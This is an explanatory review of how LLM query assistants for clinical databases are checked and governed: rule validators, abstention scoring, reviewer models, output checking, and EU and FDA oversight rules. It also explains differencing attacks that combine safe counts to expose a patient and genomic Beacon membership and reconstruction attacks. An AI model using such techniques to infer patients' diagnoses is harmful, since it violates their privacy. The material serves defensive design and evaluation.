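One of the two faults the slides name is that the query searches the wrong column. OMOP stores each diagnosis both as a standard concept and as the hospital's original code. The query looks for 201826, the standard number for type 2 diabetes, in the original-code column. At a hospital that uses the ICD-10 coding system, that column holds different numbers, so the query would find no patients. Where the original records use SNOMED instead, the two columns can hold the same number, which may be why the example found any patients.

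The other fault concerns the date. OMOP has a table of observation periods, the spans for which a database should hold a patient's full records. The data may include a diagnosis from outside these periods but lack much of the patient's care from that time. The rule therefore requires any query with a date limit to check it against the observation period.

Both faults are real, but the slides do not list the worst one. The query never restricts the drug. It returns everyone with a matching diabetes diagnosis and any drug record at all, including a patient whose only prescription was a week of antibiotics. It also could not have produced both of the model's figures, since it returns a single list. Repairing the two named faults gives this:

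```sql
SELECT diagnosis.person_id
FROM condition_occurrence AS diagnosis
JOIN drug_exposure AS drug
  ON diagnosis.person_id = drug.person_id
JOIN observation_period AS period
  ON diagnosis.person_id = period.person_id
WHERE diagnosis.condition_concept_id = 201826
  AND diagnosis.condition_start_date >= '2015-01-01'
  AND diagnosis.condition_start_date
      BETWEEN period.observation_period_start_date
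          AND period.observation_period_end_date;
```

The patient on antibiotics is still in the list.

FastSSV receives only the SQL, so it cannot detect that metformin is missing. The repaired query would be a fair start if the question were which patients diagnosed with diabetes since 2015 have ever had a prescription. A rule that flags any query joining the drug table without naming a drug would catch this example, but it would also stop a researcher who wanted patients on any drug.

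### Errors, warnings and rules that come and go

Whether FastSSV would block the original query depends on a setting. FastOMOP's *FastSSV Rules Reference*, a catalogue of 154 rules, divides violations into errors, which will produce wrong results, and warnings, which may do so "depending on data quality or study intent". Violating the rule about the original-code column gives a warning. The catalogue lists a violation of the observation-period rule as a warning in its summary table but as an error in the detailed entry.

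By default, FastOMOP's *FastSSV* software marks a query invalid only for errors, not for warnings. The page for version 0.3.0 shows a query that looks for aspirin by searching drug names for "aspirin". The query gets three warnings but is still marked `"is_valid": true`, so a hospital that relied only on that result would run it. A strict setting turns some warnings into errors.

Blocking on every warning also causes problems. One rule, about retired codes, gives no warnings by default because so many real queries break it that, according to the catalogue, it would "dilute every other rule". Hospitals have had this problem with prescribing software. *From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues) cites override rates of about 90% for drug alerts not tailored to the patient.

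The same tension may explain a change between versions. An early release of FastOMOP's *FastSSV*, with 11 rules, treated a search for a specific drug or condition without its narrower codes as an error. Its documentation gave the example of metformin, where a search for the ingredient alone misses every specific formulation. The later catalogue does not list this rule, and it presents a search for two diabetes concepts by number as correct, on the grounds that whoever chose specific codes presumably knew what they were doing. That is a poor assumption about a language model, though a sensible one about an analyst who has already expanded the list by hand. A hospital that relies on FastSSV should add this check itself, because missing narrower codes are probably why the query in Seoul missed about 97% of its type 2 diabetes patients.

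Rules can check much more when an organisation writes down its own definitions, as *GROUND* (2026) shows with a system for business data on car repairs. The system checks that every table exists, that joins follow an approved list, that the query uses the approved formula for a measure, and that required filters are present. It also requires queries that count repair orders to count each one once, which guards against the kind of double counting that turned 40% into 67% in the earlier example. If a check fails, the model gets the list of failures and must fix the query or abstain, with up to three revisions. But the test of the system reuses the same checks, so those checks cannot reveal errors that the rules don't cover.

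### Forty blocked requests

Permission limits come closer to a guarantee than any other automatic check. In FastOMOP, the server between the language model and the database allows only listed operations and tables, and nothing the model writes can switch it off. Moeller-Grell and colleagues tested it with 20 prohibited requests, such as "Drop the person table from the database", and it blocked all 20. The system also rejected all 20 questions unrelated to the database.

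These are good results on a small and mostly easy test. The unrelated questions included the weather in London and the winner of the 2022 World Cup. A harder test would use clinical questions that sound answerable but are not, such as how many patients swallowed their tablets. A system with a perfect score on 20 requests could still have a true failure rate of about one in seven. Moeller-Grell and colleagues call for larger attacks on the system.

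They measured whether the answers were right separately, on 2,047 questions built from 56 templates:

| Database | Questions | Correct result | Correct on questions about a single drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records, 27 patients | 680 | 94% | 95% of 20 |
| Lancashire Teaching Hospitals | 266 | 86.5% | 50% of 30 |
| MIMIC-IV, from a Boston hospital | 1,101 | 84% | 80% of 150 |

At Lancashire, the system got half of the single-drug questions wrong, such as "How many patients are taking dalteparin?" Accuracy fell to 40% on questions with three or more concepts. Moeller-Grell and colleagues attribute this to a search tool that matches text and to the many searches exceeding the model's context window.

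Clinicians' own questions would probably be harder. The templates use exact vocabulary names, such as "heparin sodium, porcine 5000 UNT/ML Injectable Solution", and the team had tuned the system's instructions on one question from each template. The test also left out questions with no matching patients.

Moeller-Grell and colleagues conclude that the reliability gap comes from the architecture, not the model's ability. Their results support this for forbidden actions, which the server can stop whatever the model does, but not for errors in meaning, because a query for the wrong drug doesn't violate any permissions.

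### Scoring a refusal

The team calls its accuracy figures "reliability scores", a term from a 2024 competition called EHRSQL. There it meant something stricter. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, gave eight teams 1,167 questions about hospital records, of which 233 were unanswerable, for example because they asked about a column that did not exist. Each response scored as follows:

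| | System answers | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 if right, −*c* if wrong | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | −*c* | 1 |

The reliability score is the average over all questions, as a percentage. The penalty *c* is how much worse a wrong answer scores than no answer. The main ranking used *c* = 10, so one wrong answer cancelled ten right ones.

| Team | Score, *c* = 0 | Score, *c* = 10 | Wrong answers (calculated) |
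|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2% | 81.3% | 8 |
| PromptMind | 82.6% | 74.9% | 9 |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.1% | −713.4% | 849 |
| Refusing every question | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |

The last column follows from the other two, because raising *c* from 0 to 10 lowers the score by ten times the share of wrong answers. The winning team's score fell by 6.85 points, so 0.685% of its system's responses were wrong, or 8 out of 1,167. The system must also have declined about 130 answerable questions, roughly one in seven, which partly explains why it was rarely wrong.

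PromptMind's system had three models each write a query and abstained unless all three agreed. Another team's system abstained when its model gave its own SQL a low probability. Agreement is a good test for slips and instability, but three models can misread a question in the same way. If all of them take "new hypertension diagnoses" to mean any hypertension diagnosis this year, the system will still answer.

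The teams' scores are somewhat inflated. Most of the question templates also appeared in the training data, and the winner trained further on its own guessed answers to the test questions. A hospital answering one question at a time could not do this in the same way.

FastOMOP's published formula for its reliability score covers only answerable questions and has no penalty, which makes it ordinary accuracy. Suppose that a fifth of the questions on the Boston data were unanswerable, as in EHRSQL, and that the system refused them all. If every other failure was a wrong answer rather than a timeout or a refusal, the score with *c* = 10 would be

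0.8 × (0.84 − 10 × 0.16) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ −0.41

or −41%, which is worse than refusing every question. Moeller-Grell and colleagues also write that leading models failed to reach positive scores in EHRSQL. That is true only at the harshest penalty, where one mistake outweighs everything else. At *c* = 10, seven of the eight teams scored above zero.

The penalty also determines how sure a system should be before it answers. If a question is answerable and the system has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering is better only if

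*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of *c* = 10, the system should be at least 91% confident to answer. With *c* = 1, 50% is enough. Software can apply this threshold, but people have to choose it. A rough count to check whether a study is feasible might justify a low penalty, while a figure for a national audit might justify a very high one.

### A second model reads the question

Unlike FastSSV, a second language model can compare the query with the user's question, so it would very likely detect that the metformin query never mentions metformin. *ErrorLLM* (2026) combines the two methods for this reason. Fixed rules find mismatches in structure, and a trained model checks for errors of meaning that the rules miss. In *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026), the second model receives the question, the SQL and the first few rows of the result.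 If it rejects the query, its explanation goes back to the first model for another attempt. A hospital that doesn't let models read patient rows would have to leave out the result rows or run the reviewing model on its own computers.

Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues built CLEAR-Med, the most careful clinical design of this kind, for trial data on 532 newborns with brain injury from a lack of oxygen (*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis*, 2026). An OpenAI model writes and runs the SQL and drafts an answer. Fixed checks then test, among other things, whether the SQL only reads data, the denominator is present, and the arithmetic and units are right. If the draft passes, Anthropic's Claude reviews it along with the question, the SQL, the result and a card of clinical constraints that people wrote in advance.

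Claude, the reviewing model, can accept, request a repair or abstain, but it may not supply a corrected number. For a repair, it sends an instruction to the first model, which writes and runs new SQL, and all the checks start again. The system allows one repair and abstains after a second failure or if Claude is unavailable. The limit prevents the system from retrying until a query happens to pass.

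Dehkalani and colleagues prove that any answer the system gives has every property its fixed checks test for, provided that the checks are sound and the database runs the SQL faithfully. The proof is short because the system is designed to answer only if all checks pass. The guarantee does not cover the meaning of a word such as "currently" unless a check tests for it.

Only the first model has been tested so far. Of its 125 responses, 83 (66.4%) were correct, compared with 15 for a model that read the table as text and had no database tools. The responses came from only 25 questions, each asked five times, so the uncertainty around the 66.4% is wide, from 48% to 83%. All 25 responses to counting questions were correct, but only 9 of the 30 responses to questions comparing groups were. Nobody has yet measured how many of the 42 wrong responses Claude would have stopped, or how many of the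 83 correct ones it would have refused.

### Checking a study plan before the code

Software can check more in a whole study than in a single query. ProCARE (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the model fill in a typed plan before it writes any code. Each part of a typed plan has a fixed place and accepts only certain kinds of entry. The plan covers the study design, the unit of analysis (patients or visits, for example), the joins, the starting date and follow-up, the role of each variable, the statistical method and the claims allowed in the report.

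Software first compares the plan with a profile of the data. If the plan uses a column that does not exist, or a follow-up window that the records cannot support, the system repairs the plan, reduces the study to a simpler description or stops. After each run of the code, further checks list any problems, their locations and the allowed repairs. Finally, the system includes a sentence in the report only if it can link that sentence to a result, a piece of code or a stated assumption.

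Fan and colleagues ran 36 tasks on the records of 1,295 people with liver cancer:

| System | Code runs | Claims traceable to evidence | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86% | 66% | 16% |
| Codex | 89% | 69% | 14% |
| ProCARE | 92% | 90% | 6% |

The clearest evidence for automatic checks comes from comparing results from the same model with and without them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro on its own produced code that ran in 13% of tasks. This rose to 79% when the model was given the data profile, a list of required outputs, feedback from the checks and a chance to repair its work, and to 92% in the full ProCARE system. When Fan and colleagues removed the step that links claims to evidence, unsupported claims rose from 6% to 26%.

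These scores measure whether the code ran and whether the report stayed within the plan and the evidence. None of them compares a study's result with a known right answer, and Fan and colleagues say that passing the checks does not establish clinical or causal validity. A study could start follow-up at diagnosis when the clinician meant the start of treatment, and every claim would still be traceable. The typed plan would be a good point for human review because it lists such choices in fixed places, but ProCARE moves on to the code as soon as the software accepts the plan.

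### How many wrong answers pass

Few studies directly measure what errors get past automatic checks, and the best one uses business data. For *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Morris Lee (2026) built QueryProof, a system in which a small language model writes SQL for an invented online shop and an invented software company. Rules check the query before it runs, and further rules check the result for missing filters, a missing time period, empty tables and impossible values.

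The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. But among the answers that passed, 14 of 86 (16%) were wrong in the development set and 8 of 24 (33%) in a second set. A failed check was therefore strong evidence of an error, but an answer that passed still had a substantial chance of being wrong. If a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong queries and rejects 5% of correct ones then reviewed the answers that passed, about 8% of those approved would be wrong in the first set and 17% in the second.

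On a final set of 80 tasks, QueryProof gave 37 answers. The 24 answers to questions with a single right answer were all correct. The other 13 were to questions it should not have answered, because four were ambiguous and nine asked for something the data could not provide. It also refused 12 questions it could have answered. Counting the 13 answers it should not have given as errors, QueryProof was wrong in 35% of its answers, compared with 75% for a larger model without the rules or the definitions behind them, so the system as a whole reduced errors considerably.

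The exact rates would not carry over to a hospital, because the data are artificial, the model is small by current standards, and one person designed the questions, the rules and the scoring. Lee also found phrases from the final test among the rules and removed them before the run, but acknowledges that this does not make the test clean. Still, the final errors fit the pattern of the metformin example. The rules worked well for computing answers but poorly for determining whether a question could be answered at all.

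QueryProof's treatment of ambiguity is worth copying. If a company has defined two kinds of revenue and a user asks for "revenue", a rule makes the system ask which one. When Lee let the model decide instead, it correctly answered a few more questions that needed no clarification, but gave four times as many wrong answers to ambiguous ones. A hospital could define "new diagnosis" in two ways, one for research and one for audit, and the software would then have to ask which one the user meant. The rule only covers ambiguities that somebody has written down.

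### Who should check what

Automatic checks should run before a person sees the query, so that the reviewer doesn't have to look for errors that software can find. A failed check also often leads to a repair, which has to be made before approval. After approval, software should still enforce permission limits, but only by blocking the query, never by rewriting it.

| Question | Who should settle it |
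|---|---|
| Does the query only read tables that this user may see? | Software, with no exceptions at the checkpoint |
| Do the columns and joins exist, and does the query use them correctly? | Software |
| Does the query break a rule that has legitimate exceptions? | Software flags it, the person decides |
| Does the SQL leave out or add something compared with the question? | A second model flags it, the person decides |
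| Which patients, drugs and dates did the user mean? | The person who asked |
| How bad would a wrong answer be, compared with none? | The person who will use the answer |

The third row covers cases like the original-code column, which is wrong for finding diabetes patients but right for a data manager checking how the hospital converted its records. FastSSV's catalogue allows for this use, while FastOMOP's list of prohibited requests includes one for original drug codes. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar division for clinical AI, in a system they have not built. Software would enforce the part of medical guidance that a computer can apply strictly, and clinicians could depart from the rest if they signed and gave a reason.

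In the fourth row, a second model is more useful for raising questions than for giving a verdict, because a verdict might discourage a closer look. For the metformin request, the software should first repair the column and the link to the observation period. The second model should then report that the query does not filter by drug, and the first model should add a filter for metformin and its narrower codes. The clinician would see the new query and decide whether to leave out people diagnosed before 2015 and how recent a prescription must be to count as "on metformin".

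## What a correct, approved query can still get wrong

Between November 2020 and January 2023, general practitioners in England recorded a code for long COVID (symptoms that last for weeks or months after a coronavirus infection) for 55,465 of 19 million adults. Henderson, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical coding of long COVID in primary care 2020–2023*, identified these patients using a published list of 15 codes and publicly available programs, and nothing suggests a mistake in either. Yet in a national survey from the same period, an estimated 2.1 million people reported having long COVID. A reviewer could have checked every code and every line of the analysis and still approved a count that missed most people with the condition.

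### Records that leave patients out

The two figures cover different populations, so dividing one by the other would not give the share of cases the records missed, but that share can be roughly estimated. Henderson and colleagues assume that one in ten of England's 20 million or so recorded infections led to long COVID, giving two million cases. Their database covers about 40% of practices, so it should contain around 800,000 of them, and 55,465 is 7% of that. Nobody knows the true number, and some people who report long COVID may have another illness. Even if half of the 800,000 did not have long COVID, the records would still miss more than four in five of the rest.

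A patient can have a disease that is not coded in the database. Some patients never went to their doctor, and some doctors did not make the diagnosis or described it only in free text, which the database leaves out. Some patients with a code may also not have the disease. Of the 55,465 people with a long COVID code, 35,440 had no diagnosis code, only a code for something like a referral to a long COVID clinic, and the clinic may have decided that they did not have long COVID.

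Requiring a positive coronavirus test at least 12 weeks earlier would remove 59% of the people the query found, because their records contain no such test. On a confirmation screen, this condition would still look like good practice, since it is an obvious way to make the query stricter.

If every practice missed the same share of cases, comparisons between places would still be sound. Walker, MacKenna and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical coding of long COVID in English primary care*, show that practices differ widely. They ran one set of programs on the records of 58 million people, held by the two main suppliers of software to English practices, EMIS and TPP. By April 2021, more than a quarter of practices (26.7%) had never used a long COVID code. London appeared to have almost three times as much long COVID as the East of England:

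| Patients with a long COVID code, per 100,000 | London | East of England |
|---|---|---|
| All practices | 55.6 | 20.3 |
| Practices using EMIS | 64.3 | 37.6 |
| Practices using TPP | 15.6 | 16.2 |

The difference between the regions disappears among practices that use TPP and shrinks among those that use EMIS. Much of the overall gap arises because about four in five Londoners are registered with an EMIS practice, while about four in five people in the East of England are registered with a TPP practice. Walker and colleagues asked clinicians and both suppliers why EMIS practices used the codes more and got no clear answer, but they suspect the design of the screens. None of the codes contained the words "long COVID", so a doctor who searched for that phrase may not have found them. A planner who used the top row to decide where to open clinics would partly be responding to a difference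 in software.

Patients also enter and leave the database. Suppose a practice's database holds only current patients, and a manager asks what share of those diagnosed with heart failure in 2021 are still alive. The correct query returns 100%, because the practice has removed everyone who died. Henderson and colleagues avoided this by counting each person only for the time they were registered, up to death or departure. They also excluded the first 90 days after someone joined a practice, when older records might still be arriving.

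A reviewer cannot find such gaps by reading the query. Someone has to compare the answer with a source outside the records, which has become harder for long COVID because the national survey stopped collecting data in March 2023. A query assistant can at least label its answers accurately, by describing the 55,465 people as "patients with a recorded long COVID code", as Henderson and colleagues do throughout, rather than as "patients with long COVID".

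### Two safe counts that expose one person

An accurate answer can still do harm if it reveals something about a patient to someone who has no right to know. Imagine a village where one resident, whom everybody knows, is over 90. A manager who may see counts but not individual records gets approval for two queries:

| Query | Count |
|---|---|
| Patients in the village with a diagnosis of depression | 12 |
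| Patients in the village aged 90 or under with a diagnosis of depression | 11 |

Neither count identifies anybody on its own, and both would pass a rule that hides numbers below 10. But subtracting one from the other reveals that the resident over 90 has a diagnosis of depression. Statisticians call this differencing. It can also happen by accident, for instance when a user sees a result, corrects an age limit and reruns the query.

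Rounding gives only partial protection. Rounded to the nearest 5, both counts become 10 and the difference disappears. But if the true counts were 13 and 12, the rounded ones would be 15 and 10. Anyone who knows that the two groups differ by only one person could then work out the exact counts and that person's diagnosis. This happens for one in five possible counts, and someone can try again by adding a neighbouring village to both queries.

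Software could compare each new query with earlier ones and refuse it if the two groups differ by fewer than 10 people. That would stop the pair above but not a set of three queries. Suppose 40 patients in a larger village have depression, 25 of them women and 14 of them men aged 90 or under. Any two of these groups differ by at least 15 people, but subtracting 25 and 14 from 40 shows that one man over 90 has depression.

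Rerunning the same query after new records are added can reveal a patient's diagnosis, just as changing a condition can. If a saved query counts 12 patients with a diagnosis on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, and only one patient was added in between, anyone who knows who that patient is can tell that they have the diagnosis.

### What yes-or-no answers revealed

Genomic Beacons, the collections that AskBeacon searches, originally didn't give out counts. They answered only yes or no when a researcher asked whether anyone in a collection had a particular genetic variant at a particular position. *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (Shringarpure and Bustamante, 2015) showed that many such answers together can reveal whether a particular person is in the collection.

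Whoever tries this must already have the person's genome, or that of a close relative, and asks about variants the person is known to carry. If the person is in the collection, the answer is yes every time, apart from errors in the data. If not, a yes can come only from someone else with the same variant. Take a variant found on one in 10,000 copies of a chromosome, and a collection of 1,000 other people, who have 2,000 copies between them. The chance that at least one of them carries it is

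1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

One yes therefore means little. Three in a row, for unrelated variants this rare, would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time.

Shringarpure and Bustamante used a more general method that does not depend on picking rare variants. *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* (Al Aziz, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2017) explains that in Shringarpure and Bustamante's simulations, 5,000 queries were enough to detect a person, or even a relative, in a Beacon of 1,000 people. Shringarpure and Bustamante also detected a real volunteer's genome in a live Beacon with 1,000 queries. Many collections cover a single condition, such as autism, so detecting that someone is in one can reveal a diagnosis.

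The Beacon Project's own account, *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons* (Fiume, Cupak and colleagues, 2019), accepts the finding but points out that anyone who holds a person's genome has already invaded their privacy, arguably more seriously. This is a fair point about the genome, but a diagnosis may be new information. Fiume and colleagues list several protections:

- registration or individual approval for access to sensitive collections
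- terms of use that forbid identifying people
- limits on the number of queries
- merging small collections so that nobody can tell which one an answer came from
- an "information budget" for each user

These are options for whoever runs a Beacon. Fromont, Moldes and colleagues (2024), in *Twelve quick tips for deploying a Beacon*, note that the standard recommends secure settings but does not require them. Current Beacons can also return counts or full records if the data's owner allows it.

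The information budget is the only one of these protections that directly targets combined answers. *The Portuguese Beacon* (Oliveira, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Beacon to use one. Each user has a separate budget for every person in the data. An answer that depends on a person uses some of that person's budget, and rarer variants use more. If a query would exceed the budget, the Beacon answers as if nobody had the variant. In simulated attacks, this cut the attacker off after an average of 20 queries.

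The price is that the Beacon deliberately gives some honest researchers wrong answers. Oliveira and colleagues measured how soon this happened to simulated researchers who asked about random variants:

| People in the collection | Average correct answers before the first altered one | Researchers whose first answer was altered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,504 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 25,000 | 8.3 | 2% |
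| 100,000 | 32.5 | 0% |

Several users could still pool their answers, so Oliveira and colleagues keep the exact size of the budget secret. The budget also applies only to yes-or-no queries by people without full access to a collection.

Later work weakens the argument that an attacker must already have the person's genome. Saleem, Cicek and Sav (2025), in *Beacon Reconstruction Attack*, rebuilt parts of participants' genomes from a Beacon's answers and public statistics about which variants tend to occur together. For 1,000 variants in a collection of 50 people, their reconstruction had an F1 score of 70%, compared with 45% for a simpler method. Fifty people is a very small collection, and a score of 70% leaves many errors. The risk was much higher when a Beacon also reported how common each variant was.

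### AskBeacon's claim that data cannot leak

The abstract of the published AskBeacon paper states that, because of the system's safeguards, "data cannot be leaked or falsified". This claim is partly well founded. Wickramarachchi and colleagues describe fixed software that retrieves the data with the user's own access rights, so a model that makes a mistake or is manipulated cannot fetch records the user is barred from seeing or add invented patients to the table.

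However, access rights apply to one answer at a time. The manager in the village example was entitled to both counts but not to the resident's diagnosis, which the manager could work out by comparing them. AskBeacon may make this easier, since it keeps the conditions from earlier questions and lets users run several queries in separate tabs. Typing "now leave out anyone over 90" could be enough to produce the second count.

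Asking the user to confirm each query does not prevent disclosure. The user may be the best judge of what the question meant, but may also learn too much from the answer, so somebody else, or software with a record of earlier answers, has to check for disclosure.

Small groups are a problem even without subtraction. A pie chart of three people with a rare disease, divided by sex, may be enough for a colleague to recognize one of them. The AskBeacon paper's security section mentions no minimum group size. A Beacon's operator could set one, but it would be part of the Beacon, not AskBeacon.

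Users can also pass data to the model themselves. They might paste a table of results into the chat to ask what it means, or type a patient's details into a question. The text then goes to the company that runs the model, unless the hospital runs its own. Wickramarachchi and colleagues write that the data are never exposed to the model "directly", which leaves room for exposure through the user. CELEC and the Nottinghamshire assistant also keep patient records away from their models, but neither can stop a user from copying and pasting. Software could scan messages for tables and patient numbers before sending them, though it would miss a sentence such as "only one of them is a man".

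The word "falsified" is also too strong, because the model still writes the analysis script, and an error in that script can make the chart wrong even if the retrieved table is right.

### Checking results before they leave

To prevent disclosure, secure research environments have researchers analyse patient data on a protected system and release results only after trained staff have inspected them. OpenSAFELY, the platform that both long COVID studies used, works this way. According to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023), OpenSAFELY's checkers take a course and must then pass an assessment with practice requests and an essay-style question. The Office for National Statistics has two people check every result independently, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*, which describes a trial there.

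Output checkers see something that a person approving a query in advance cannot, namely how many patients are behind each number. They follow rules such as these:

| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Hide counts below a minimum | Three patients whom a colleague could recognize |
| Round the remaining counts | Working out a hidden count from the total, as in 30 − 27 = 3 |
| Look closely at zeros | A clinic where no HIV test was negative, which reveals everyone's result |
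| Do not publish the highest or lowest value | The age of the oldest patient |
| Hide totals that come mostly from one or two people | A ward's drug costs, nearly all for one patient |

The minimum count that can be shown varies. Henderson and colleagues hid counts below 10 and rounded the others to the nearest 5, while Walker and colleagues hid counts of 5 or fewer. Many environments treat these numbers as starting points. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) explains that a researcher can ask for an exception by showing that the result is safe, that it matters and that the case is unusual. For example, a table can safely show that nobody born without a certain organ has cancer of that organ, because that zero reveals nothing.

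Output checking is manageable at its present scale. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, typically with five files each. Staff answered 91% within a week. Of 75 timed reviews, about 55% took less than ten minutes and 95% less than half an hour, though the few longer ones took almost a third of the total time. By the end of the period, more than 40 requests were arriving each month, which is about seven hours of work at ten minutes each. If query assistants led researchers to submit ten times as many results, checking would take about 67 hours a month. Preen and colleagues quote a warning that staff shortages already limit how far such research environments can grow.

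Preen and colleagues' toolkit, SACRO, is meant to reduce the checkers' work. A researcher puts "acro" in front of an ordinary command for making a table. The software produces the table, tests it against the environment's rules and marks it as passed, failed or in need of review. A pass means only that the table has met the minimum tests. The researcher can then hide the risky cells or ask for an exception, and a checker sees the table with the problems highlighted.

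The version that Preen and colleagues describe examines each table as the researcher makes it, with no other tables for comparison, so it does not look for differences between tables. Few environments have clear rules for such comparisons anyway. The village's counts of 12 and 11 would both pass. A checker who remembered the earlier table might notice the problem, but probably not if another team had requested that table months before.

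There is little evidence of how well the tool works. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the project's final report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, includes a finding by a secure environment in Grampian, Scotland, that the tool was as accurate as a human checker on past requests, but the report gives no numbers. Green's *Testing SACRO in the wild* describes early users whose statistical software was too old for the tool or who typed commands it could not interpret. The trial at the Office for National Statistics was meant to compare the tool with manual checking, but DARE UK's description of the trial contains no results.

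There is even less evidence on human checkers. The Bennett Institute's figures show how quickly they work, but not how many unsafe results they let through. Like a wrong query, an unsafe release gives no sign of the mistake, and nobody learns of it unless someone identifies a patient and says so. Output checkers also don't protect against wrong answers. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), OpenSAFELY's checkers have no direct access to the raw data, and their job is to judge whether a result could identify someone. The count of 55,465 would pass that check whether or not it was correct.

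An environment could test its checkers the way a hospital could test its query reviewers, by planting unsafe results made from artificial records and measuring how many they catch. Some should be easy to spot, such as a table with a count of 2. Others should be pairs of counts, such as 12 and 11, submitted several weeks apart under different researchers' names.

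## Who answers for an approved query

Suppose a doctor approves a query for diabetes patients who are overdue for a check, and the list leaves out someone who later loses their sight. The doctor, the company that built the tool and the hospital that bought it could each blame one of the others. European and American rules both address human review of medical AI, but neither covers every use of a query tool. Neither applies to the Nottinghamshire assistant, because England is outside both jurisdictions.

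### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the makers of these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Whoever does the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output"
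- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

A checkpoint would help people override the system, but Article 14 does not generally require a system to wait for approval. It requires confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

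The duty about over-reliance is also weak, because it concerns awareness, and training does not seem to have kept many of the physicians in the Pakistan trial from being misled by wrong advice.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing Article 14's wording. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Even an unchanged system must comply by 2 August 2030 if it is intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals.

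The Commission may also reduce the Act's requirements for medical devices. By August 2027 it must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit several of the requirements there, including Article 14.

### The FDA's test of independent review

American law approaches the question from the other side, by defining which software escapes regulation as a medical device. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets them in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on 29 January 2026 and still lists as final. The guidance is not binding, but the statute is. To be exempt, the software must:

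1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings
2. work with medical information, about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines
3. support a health professional's judgement without replacing it
4. let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show any gaps in the patient's data. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything.

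One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its users have enough time and training to review the suggestions, but the tool fails because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it considered or which variables mattered most. A Confirm button would not fix that. A query assistant that showed a concept's name but not its codes would have a similar weakness.

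Both rules are meant to make review possible, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The FDA does note that some developers may need to test their software with users.

### A count, a recall list and a patient

Whether either rule applies depends largely on what the tool is for. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) ranks medical language models by what they may do. It places collecting and combining facts from records below advising on a patient's care, and preparing an order for a clinician to sign above both. The same query tool could move from collecting facts to advising on care without any change to its software.

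A tool might search for people with type 2 diabetes and the results of their HbA1c tests, which reflect average blood sugar over recent months. A researcher might use it to count the patients who have not been tested in the past year. A practice might want those patients' names to call them in. A doctor might ask how often patients like the one they are treating had dangerously low blood sugar on a certain drug, and use the figure to choose a treatment.

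| Use | Article 14 | US regulation as a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Research count | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| List of patients to call in | Depends on the purpose the maker states | Probably does not apply if a professional can check why each patient is listed |
| Figure for one patient's treatment | Probably applies from August 2028 if the maker intends this use | Probably applies if the maker intends this use |

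The research count is the easiest case. In the EU, software meant only for epidemiology is generally not a medical device, because it does not act for the benefit of an individual patient, and counting patients is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but a general hospital query tool would not qualify. In the United States, a count is not a recommendation about anyone's care. The FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) point out in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the statute also exempts administrative support of a health care facility. The exemption's examples include information about patient populations. Data protection law and research ethics rules still apply to the count.

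The recall list closely resembles one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, a reminder to order HbA1c tests for diabetic patients based on their diagnosis, the date of their last test and practice guidelines. The exemption depends on independent review, so the list would probably qualify if it showed each patient's diagnosis and last test date, but might not if it gave only names.

But a doctor can review only the patients on the list. If the query left out the narrower diabetes codes, as probably happened in Seoul, every row could be correct while most of the patients were missing. The FDA recognizes errors of omission, in which a professional fails to act because the software gave no prompt, but its advice on independent review is mainly about explaining the recommendations that do appear.

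In Europe, the tool may fall outside medical device law if its maker sells it for finding records, but may be covered if the maker sells it for identifying patients who need treatment. The European Union's 2026 changes add another test for tools built into a larger medical device. Software used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. A maker could argue that a recall list serves only efficiency, but the patient who lost their sight could reasonably answer that its failure endangered their health.

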